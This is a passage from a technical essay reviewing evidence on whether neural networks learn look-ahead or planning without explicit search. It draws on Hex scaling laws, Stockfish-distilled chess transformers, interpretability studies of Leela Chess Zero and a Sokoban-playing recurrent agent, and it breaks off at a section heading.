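A larger problem with the exchange is that Byrnes and Gwern were partly arguing about different things. Byrnes made a claim about whether a network can efficiently run a certain algorithm, while Gwern's bet was about whether a network can match that algorithm's results. A network could match the results without running the algorithm efficiently, and the original post describes how. Byrnes wrote that people store the results of earlier deliberation for quick lookup later, and that AlphaZero's training does something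 similar. If this process, called distillation, works well enough, Gwern could win his bet with a network that never searches.

### How much training does a search cost?

The experiments Gwern cited come from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, using a version of AlphaZero. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play one another. He fixed the rating scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. His best agents played about as well as MoHex.

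Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of its games.

All of those agents used a 64-node search tree, in training and in play. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of the tree they used in play, from 512 nodes down to 1. With one node, the program does not look ahead and plays straight from the network. Many combinations of training and search reached the same rating. For the same rating, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the computation used in play by a factor of about 15.

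Suppose we want to cut the search by a factor S without losing strength. The required increase in training is

training multiplier = 10^(log S / log 15) ≈ S^0.85.

Going from 512 nodes to 1 means S = 512. Since 15 to the power 2.3 is about 512, this takes 2.3 orders of magnitude more training computation, or about 200 times as much. Going from 64 nodes to 1 takes about 34 times as much. These figures assume that the computation per node stays constant, which is only roughly right because some of the extra training computation may go into a larger network that is slower to run.

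A factor of two hundred is within Gwern's range of ten to a thousand, and the extra training could be worthwhile for a system that will play a great many games, since training happens once and search happens on every move. LGS doubted that Jones's work applied to MuZero at all, which seems too dismissive because AlphaZero and MuZero train their policies in nearly the same way and Jones measured the trade-off between training and search all the way down to a single node. But Gwern took the work as verifying that anything tree search does can be efficiently distilled into a network that trains for longer, and it falls well short of showing that.

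The networks learned from games played with a 64-node search, so training them 200 times as much mostly means running far more searches in advance and storing the results. The experiment shows that search during training can replace search during play. Neither it nor MuZero's results show how a network would perform with no search to learn from.

Hex on a 9×9 board is also a small game. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play, and one graphics card could train an agent to that level in under three hours. Search can't improve a network that already plays perfectly, so on this board a large enough policy will play as well without search as with it. Nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play in full-sized Go, where search may still have much more to add. Jones cautioned that the patterns might be peculiar to Hex.

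Jones's node counts also don't carry over directly to other systems, because his modified search needs far fewer nodes than the standard one. The formula gives a training multiplier of about 300 for MuZero's 800 simulations per move, but those simulations are not equivalent to 800 nodes in his program. Nor can the result be attributed to network size alone, because he increased training computation by using deeper networks, wider networks and longer runs at the same time.

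Jones was surprised that computation in training and computation in play could so easily replace each other, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation in play. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that might arise.

### Distilling Stockfish into a transformer

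Chess is a harder and more direct test because the teacher and the student can be entirely separate systems. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, which uses search and was the strongest chess engine at the time. "Amortized" here means that the computation for planning is done in advance, during training.

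The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in every position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Stockfish scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, c, which the researchers converted to a percentage:

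win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 c)).

An advantage of one pawn comes out at 59%, and an advantage of three pawns at 75%.

The transformer receives a position s and one legal move a, both written as text. It doesn't output a move. The range from 0% to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability to each bin. The average over the bins is the predicted value of the move:

Q(s, a) = Σ_z z · P(z | s, a).

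A short program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest Q. The program therefore compares the currently available moves, but it never generates a reply to any of them. Any look-ahead beyond the first move would have to happen inside a forward pass.

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between their transformers, Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They also tested each system on 10,000 chess puzzles.

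| System | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
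| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

The largest transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. It reached only 2299 against other programs on the same site, so how strong it looks depends a good deal on its opponents.

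Ruoss and colleagues think the network did not memorise the answers, because chess has so many possible positions that almost every new game soon reaches ones that were not in the training data. Of the positions in their ordinary test set, 14.7% did appear in the training set, mostly from the first few moves of a game. For the puzzles the figure was 1.33%, far too low to explain a success rate of 95%. They conclude that the network has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation that works on new positions. The argument is convincing against memorised positions but much less so against memorised patterns, such as the geometry of a knight fork, which can recur in millions of different positions.

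### The remaining gap

The largest transformer is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, even when Stockfish has only 50 milliseconds for each legal move. On the usual Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against the transformer.

The three transformers give some idea of how quickly size closes that gap. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters, nearly four doublings, added 234 points, or about 60 per doubling. The next doubling added 40, but each rating has an error of 15 to 18 points, so it isn't clear that the gains are shrinking. At 40 to 60 points per doubling, the network would need seven to ten more doublings to match its teacher, or between about 30 billion and 350 billion parameters. This is a very crude extrapolation from three networks, and the training data would probably have to grow too, but it suggests that Gwern's "order or three" is about right for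 chess if the trend holds. Ruoss and colleagues are more doubtful, and suggest that closing the gap may take changes to the architecture or training method, not just more scale.

Some of the gap may have little to do with look-ahead. The network's input includes the current position but hardly any of the game's history, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The labels also rate every forced checkmate at 100%, so they don't train the network to prefer mate in two to mate in ten, whereas an engine that searches can work out which is quicker.

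The teacher was also weaker than Stockfish can be. It spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 30 moves, or 1.5 seconds in total, but Stockfish rated 224 points higher when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves. The likely reason is that the labelling procedure spent as long on hopeless moves as on promising ones. A good search spends more time on the promising moves, but the student was trained to imitate one that could not.

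The comparison with AlphaZero appears to support Gwern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. AlphaZero's policy alone rates 1777, and adding search raises that to 2470. The 270-million-parameter transformer is about ten times as large as AlphaZero's network. It makes up three quarters of that difference in rating and has almost the same puzzle score as AlphaZero with search. However, AlphaZero learned from its own games and the transformer learned from Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons outside their own family of models.

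Leela's value network, used without tree search, is rated 2418, only about 50 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In that sense, a better network has nearly replaced an older system's search. But Leela's rating rises to 2858 when it also uses 400 simulations. Improving the network strengthens both its play without search and the search it guides, so by the time a network alone matches an older system that searches, the newer system with search is stronger still.

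The table also separates two methods that are both called "searchless". A policy network chooses a move in one pass, while a value network evaluates the position after each legal move, which takes about 30 passes and a program to compare the results. The value method is rated 215 points higher than the policy method for AlphaZero and 126 points higher for Leela. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues also use one pass per legal move, so their ratings do not show how well a network plays with a single pass.

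### Better architectures, and search on top of a language model

Newer chess networks have improved without growing. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how attention represents the relations between squares. This matters because neighbouring squares on a bishop's diagonal may be far apart in a written description of the board. Their network, Chessformer, matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with about a thirtieth of the computation. If a better design can reduce computation that much, extrapolating from the sizes of one family of networks will overstate the scale that searchless play requires.

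General language models get some of this ability from text. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained mainly to predict text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. It was not trained with a chess engine as its teacher, although its training text presumably included many game records.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2025) tested what search would add to a much stronger player. The researchers trained a language model on chess, Connect Four, Hex and chess with shuffled starting positions until it could reliably predict the position after a move and the value of each available move. Then they added search in two ways. In the first, a program ran a Monte Carlo tree search using the language model's predicted positions and values, with no game engine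 to correct them. In the second, the model learned to write out a search tree as text before naming its move.

Both methods made the model substantially stronger than it was without search, and in chess it reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than conventional engines do. Both are explicit search, including the second, which Schultz and colleagues call internal, because the model writes the search tree in its output. The starting model had already learned good values for moves, so if distillation had captured everything that a search could find, neither method should have helped. The gains also give some support to Byrnes's point about fixed depth, because a model that writes out a tree gets a new forward pass for every token and can work on a hard position for longer than its layers would allow in one pass.

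### What a rating leaves open

None of these results shows how the searchless networks choose a move. Each label in Ruoss and colleagues' data is a single number. If Stockfish rates a queen sacrifice at 90% because it has found a forced win six moves later, the label contains the 90% but not the six moves. The network could predict that number by reconstructing the moves internally, or by recognising that the enemy king has few squares to move to and the attacker's pieces are well placed. Training favours whichever method predicts the number more accurately.

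The puzzle scores don't settle whether the network plans ahead either. A puzzle's solution may be several moves long, and the network has to get every move right, but it starts again from the new position after each one. It could solve a four-move combination by finding a plausible attacking move four times, without working out at the start how the combination ends.

Ratings are a poor guide even to which skills a network has. The largest transformer and Leela's policy have almost identical tournament ratings, 2299 and 2292, but the transformer fails on 4.6% of the puzzles and Leela's policy on 11.4%. The smallest transformer solves as many puzzles as Leela's policy, but its rating is 267 points lower. Since networks with nearly equal ratings can differ this much in tactics, they can certainly differ in mechanism too.

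Steady improvement with scale doesn't point to planning either. Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had found some key insight, but the curves were smooth. He also noticed that a simple game reproduces his result that a player with twice the computation wins about two games in three. In this game, each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, even though neither player looks ahead. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence, but suggested that Hex players might also have a pool of strategies that grows with their computation, and that the player with the better strategy wins.

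## Do chess networks look ahead within a single pass?

Some of the best evidence that a neural network can look ahead without an external search comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. With the engine's tree search switched off, its policy network still reaches a Lichess rating above 2600. Any look-ahead must then happen within a single forward pass.

### Why Leela suits the question

Leela's policy network, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved. If so, a researcher can check whether it represents a future rook move to h4 by looking at the activations on h4, whereas language models have no such obvious place to look.

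Chess puzzles also have known solutions, so the experimenter knows in advance which future moves a network that looks ahead ought to represent.

The Leela network learned to predict the outcomes of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Because its training targets came from a planner, as those for MuZero's policy did, experiments on it can't show whether look-ahead would develop without such targets.

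### One puzzle, step by step

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Chess players would call this two moves, but studies of Leela count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third. Giving away a knight is usually a mistake, and here it is right only because of the third move.

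The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and wanted to keep only those that shallow heuristics could not solve. They used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, as a stand-in for such heuristics and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the winning side's moves more than 10% probability. They also dropped puzzles in which the full network gave any of those moves less than 50%, since a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that most of the remaining lines were forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

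To create the second input for activation patching, they added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, so that the full network's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's output barely changed. They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log-odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differed only on h6, so that square necessarily mattered most in the early layers. In the last layers g6 mattered most, as expected, because the network reads the score of the knight move partly from there. But in the middle layers the important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

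The same pattern held across the whole set. Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

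The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may have been too obvious to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may leave the first move looking as good as before.

### How the future move reaches the present one

For the checkmate on h4 to count in favour of the knight move, information about it has to travel from h4 to g6. Attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that copy information between squares, could carry it. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, 360 in all. When Jenner and colleagues patched them one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect.

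In each pass, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a pass, so one would expect removing a single weight to make almost no difference.

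Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention patterns match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook lands, except back to the square it came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but had much less access to what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this kind of intervention lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

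They also trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. Write t_1 and t_3 for the landing squares of the first and third moves, and h_y for the activations on square y. The probe estimates

Pr(t_3 = y | t_1) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t_1} + c).

The matrices U and V and the constant c are learned from the puzzles, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula mimics how L12H12 computes its attention weights. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square in 92% of puzzles, versus 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. A score this high is possible only because the researchers selected forced lines that the network solves.

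The probe shows that the network's activations contain the third move, and the interventions show that information stored at that move's landing square affects the first move. Together these results meet the definition of look-ahead. In the experiment with the piece heads, the effect depends on which piece is due to arrive. This makes it harder to argue that h4 matters because of some pattern in the present position and that the network doesn't treat the rook's arrival there as a future event.

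### What the selection of puzzles hides

Only one puzzle in forty passed the filtering, and those that did are unusual even among puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent is capturing a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the special weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the head's other weights. The study's most striking result may therefore describe a mechanism for handling sacrifices more than look-ahead in general. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and look-ahead may be unnecessary in quiet ones.

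In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this dependence by sorting puzzles by which moves share a landing square. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles but mattered less in other puzzles. In 123 puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The third move's square still mattered there, though less than in 112 puzzles, so the network may spread the computation over many heads.

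### How far ahead?

Cruz also tested puzzles with five and seven moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most patterns. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe for its square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz describes the range as up to seven moves, but that counts both players' moves and includes the one being chosen. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, so the network looks ahead at most about three of its own moves beyond the present one, with only weak evidence for the third.

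The network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. A future move tends to matter most when the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last moved, and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters least when the player moves to the square where the opponent has just landed, as in a recapture. The attention head L12H12 follows roughly the same rule at each distance, which suggests one reusable procedure rather than a separate one for each depth. However, the rule held only partly for the seventh move, and at least one five-move pattern didn't fit it.

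Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching, but the two may be compatible. A mechanism that responds to "a capture here, then a strong move there" is matching a pattern, but if it works on a representation of moves not yet played, it is also looking ahead.

### Two lines at once

To search, the network would have to consider more than one line. Cruz filtered four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and predicted a definite continuation after both. The relevant landing squares had to differ so that an intervention on one line would not affect the other, and Cruz excluded checkmates. Only about 600 positions met all the conditions.

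Patching the landing square of the third move in either line often raised the network's odds of playing the first move of the other line. Attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information backwards within each line without mixing the two. The network therefore seems to represent the continuations of two different moves in the same pass, with each affecting its choice.

This does not establish that the network compares them. The probabilities of the legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability automatically raises A's. The effects were also smaller than in the single-line experiments, and the four patterns Cruz reports had between 36 and 111 puzzles each. In at least half of the positions, the two first moves were less evenly matched than Cruz intended.

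Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined rival moves in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each attention layer and MLP with interpretable features, then found the features whose removal most changed each move's probability. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position. The overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, where random choice would give less than one. In positions where the network clearly favoured one move, the overlap was only 1.63%.

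Features for the same move also affected one another far more than they affected features for the rival move. In the clear-cut positions, removing an earlier feature changed the later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% for features for the rival move. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning.

Their measurements show that the network processes rival moves largely separately and at the same time, but not that it works out what would happen after each move. A set of unrelated heuristics, such as one for good queen captures and another for useful pawn moves, would also rely on separate features. The network's design also encourages separation, because it scores each move from the squares where the move starts and ends, and the influential features are concentrated on those squares in the later layers.

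One example from Lin and colleagues comes closer to showing how the network accounts for a move's consequences. White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends along a rank. When they copied it onto h7, as though a rook protected the pawn, the probability the network assigned to the queen capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The capture's score evidently depends on whether Black could recapture.

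The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers suppressed a feature representing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. They suggest that the pawn had made the network give too much weight to defense.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that failures of this kind are common. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, but give its size as about 95 million parameters. To see what the network would play if it stopped early, they switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the usual output stage, a technique called the logit lens. They then had the resulting policies play a tournament. They number the layers from 0, so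 layer 14 is the last.

| Last layer used | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating barely improves between layers 5 and 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. L12H12 is at the start of that rise, so look-ahead may explain some of it. However, the output stage was trained on only the final layer's output, so these ratings may understate what the earlier layers have computed.

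The network doesn't converge gradually on its final answer. In one puzzle it solves, the early layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a losing queen check, and layer 12 favours a rook move. The final output gives the correct knight sacrifice a probability of 88%.

In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on f1. That move has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where a quiet queen move to c8 is more probable. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

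An intermediate layer can also rank the correct move first without looking ahead. The early layers tend to rank captures highly, and in this example the queen capture already ranks first after layer 0, too early for look-ahead to have found the checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified it in up to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Their patching test indicated look-ahead in 86% of the forgotten puzzles on which they could run it.

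Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 tests whether the correct move depended on look-ahead. Among 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% when this weight was zeroed, compared with 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 weights were zeroed instead. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on how often the move depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead was active in most forgotten puzzles, but there is direct evidence that it produced the solution in fewer than half of those tested.

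### A preference for safe play

The forgotten solutions are mostly violent. Some 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers add a general preference for safety. To measure it, they used handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score such things as king safety and threats. For a formula c and a layer ℓ, they calculated

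Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where s is the present position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability of m according to the policy read from layer ℓ. The result is the average change in c that the layer's preferred moves would bring about. In the late layers, the preferred moves did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less to create threats.

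They then steered the network after layer 13 so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They tuned the steering strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed without steering and missed 129 it had solved. On forgotten puzzles outside that set, the same steering recovered 71.7% of the solutions. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

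These results support the idea that a preference for safety overrides solutions the network has found, but they don't prove it for every recovered puzzle. The right move in a puzzle is usually aggressive, so a push towards aggression will produce more right answers whether or not the network had worked them out. The same steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, which is hard to explain as the release of a suppressed answer. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the steering merely encouraged captures, checks and sacrifices. Measures that track such moves did tend to work better for steering, but the measure of opponent threats worked better than this tendency would predict.

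### Why finding a move doesn't mean playing it

Each layer adds to the activations on a square, and a move's final score reflects all of these contributions, only some of which come from look-ahead. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still raising that move's score at the end, but other contributions outweighed it. The last MLP is often responsible, since the network still solves 63.4% of forgotten puzzles immediately before it.

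A bias against sacrifices makes sense for a network that must play every kind of position, because most sacrifices are bad. Training adjusts the same parameters for all positions, so it can strengthen a preference that usually helps even if it does harm in rare cases. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points overall. Even on puzzles that the full network solves, the policy read from layer 13 finds the right first move only 76.7% of the time.

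Leela's training target would have favored the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. With the normal search switched on, the engine recovers the solution in 53.7% of the puzzles when limited to eight nodes, and in 92.0% with 128 nodes. Explicit search therefore improves a strong network's play partly by correcting mistakes about moves the network had already found.

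This makes it harder to infer planning from performance. A network that gets a problem wrong may still have looked ahead correctly. And if a larger network does better, it may have learned to rely on look-ahead more often without looking any further ahead.

### Look-ahead or search?

Leela's policy network looks ahead in at least some tactical positions. To count as search, it would also have to evaluate several plans and select the best. Cruz's experiments suggest that it can represent two lines at once, and its output ranks the available moves. But there is no clear evidence that it estimates how good each line's final position is and uses those estimates to choose a move. To show that, an experimenter would have to find such an estimate for each line and change the network's choice by altering it. The network might instead raise the score of any first move that leads to a promising tactic,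 without comparing where the different lines end.

The forgotten puzzles give a further reason for doubt. Leela's network produces a value for each position as well as a policy. Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's values for the positions after the correct move and after the policy's chosen move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move had the better chance of winning according to these values. A program that ran the network on both positions would therefore nearly always have picked the correct move over the policy's choice. The policy, working in one pass from the position before the move, did not reliably make even this one-step comparison.

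None of these studies tests whether larger networks look further ahead. Jenner and colleagues filtered puzzles using a weak network with about 280 times fewer parameters than the full one. Its failures are only weak evidence that size matters, because it also has a different architecture and the researchers selected the puzzles for its failure on them. They didn't test whether it looks ahead in easier positions. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in Leela networks of several widths and depths, but ran their causal tests on only one network. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to train networks of different sizes in the same way and run the look-ahead tests on each.

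## Can an agent with no built-in model learn to plan?

MuZero's and Leela's policies both learned from the results of tree searches, so neither can show whether planning would develop without a planner to learn from. Guez and colleagues built a puzzle-playing agent that can show this, because it has no built-in model of its environment, runs no search program, and learned only from rewards.

### Why a wrong push can be fatal

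The puzzle is Sokoban. An agent moves around walls on an 8×8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets within about 120 moves. It pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull. A box in a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

Other mistakes are less obvious. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent starts by moving a box one square to the right. Then, while trying to push a second box to its target, it blocks a third box from reaching its target, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent solves the same level when it begins with the second box.

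The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gets 10 for finishing the level. Each move carries a small penalty. This scoring can reward hasty pushes, and an agent that always went for the quickest point would make many levels impossible to finish.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 randomly generated levels and tested it on new ones, so memorised solutions were no help. They also made medium and hard sets from levels that earlier versions of the agent had failed to solve.

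### An agent without a search

The agent's network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory arranged as a grid. In the DRC, every square of the board has its own 32 numbers in each layer's memory, and the layer updates them using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. If i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s is the memory and f is one run through the stack, then

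s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation instead of starting again.

Training uses an ordinary reward-based method called actor-critic. After each move a_t, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(g_t − v(h_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | h_t),

where g_t is the return that followed the move, v(h_t) is the return the network had predicted, and ∇ log π is the change that would make the move more likely. Moves that turn out better than predicted become more probable, and moves that turn out worse become less probable. Nothing in this rule asks the network to predict a future position.

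Like MuZero, the DRC has an encoder, a policy and a value. It has no dynamics function, only recurrent layers that can learn whatever computation is useful. It takes its move directly from the policy, without building a search tree. MuZero's search uses the value to evaluate predicted positions, whereas the DRC's value only makes training less noisy.

DRC(3,3) has about 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues' paper lists 2.04 million, but when Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the agent, its designers told them that some of the published counts were typographical errors. Roughly 0.8 million belong to the layer that turns the finished memory into a move, so the part that might be planning has fewer than half a million parameters.

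### What the agent does with extra time

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the ordinary set. A large residual network (ResNet), which has no memory between moves, came second with 96%. Networks with built-in planning structures did much worse than DRC(3,3). I2A, which simulates futures using a learned model, solved 84%, and ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN, solved 57%.

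Guez and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use extra time. They held it still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running on the same picture. The share of medium levels solved rose by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six such "thinking steps". An agent that simply recognised positions and reacted to them would benefit little from the delay.

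The extra time mostly prevents hasty pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. On these levels, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. More time doesn't always help, though. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128.

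The agent also delays on its own, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most starting within the first five moves. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for 30 or more moves in at least 60% of the levels.

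To test whether the agent walks in circles simply because it has no clear plan, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often standing still replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to favour the delay itself. However, the network may have no separate signal for the delay, since a probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle performed poorly.

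### A plan drawn on the board

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and searched its memory for the moves it would make later. They guessed that the network would store a plan as two labels on each square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label is "never" if the agent won't make that move.

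The probe takes as input only the 32 numbers g at one square in one layer. It gives each of a label's five possible values a score, w_k · g, where w_k is a list of 32 learned weights for value k. With 160 parameters, it is far too simple to solve a puzzle itself, yet it predicted both labels much better than a probe given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to its input hardly improved its predictions, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

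Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its upcoming actions, such as left, left, up. Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they took a layer's entire memory as input. The plan is more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions. It also extends far ahead, since in Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

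When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra runs through its layers, the plan they decoded became steadily more accurate. In some levels, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, but within a few runs it switched to a longer route that worked. The researchers compared this process to a parallel search from both ends. They designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples suggest but can't establish how the network builds plans in general.

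Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether the agent uses it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to the memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels by the long route. With random weights of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

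In a harder test on standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of individual pushes and succeeded 49% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted any alternative push they could induce that didn't obviously trap the box. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better route and followed it. An agent following a stored route, like the delivery robot in the first section, would have kept to the altered route.

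### How the network builds and drops a route

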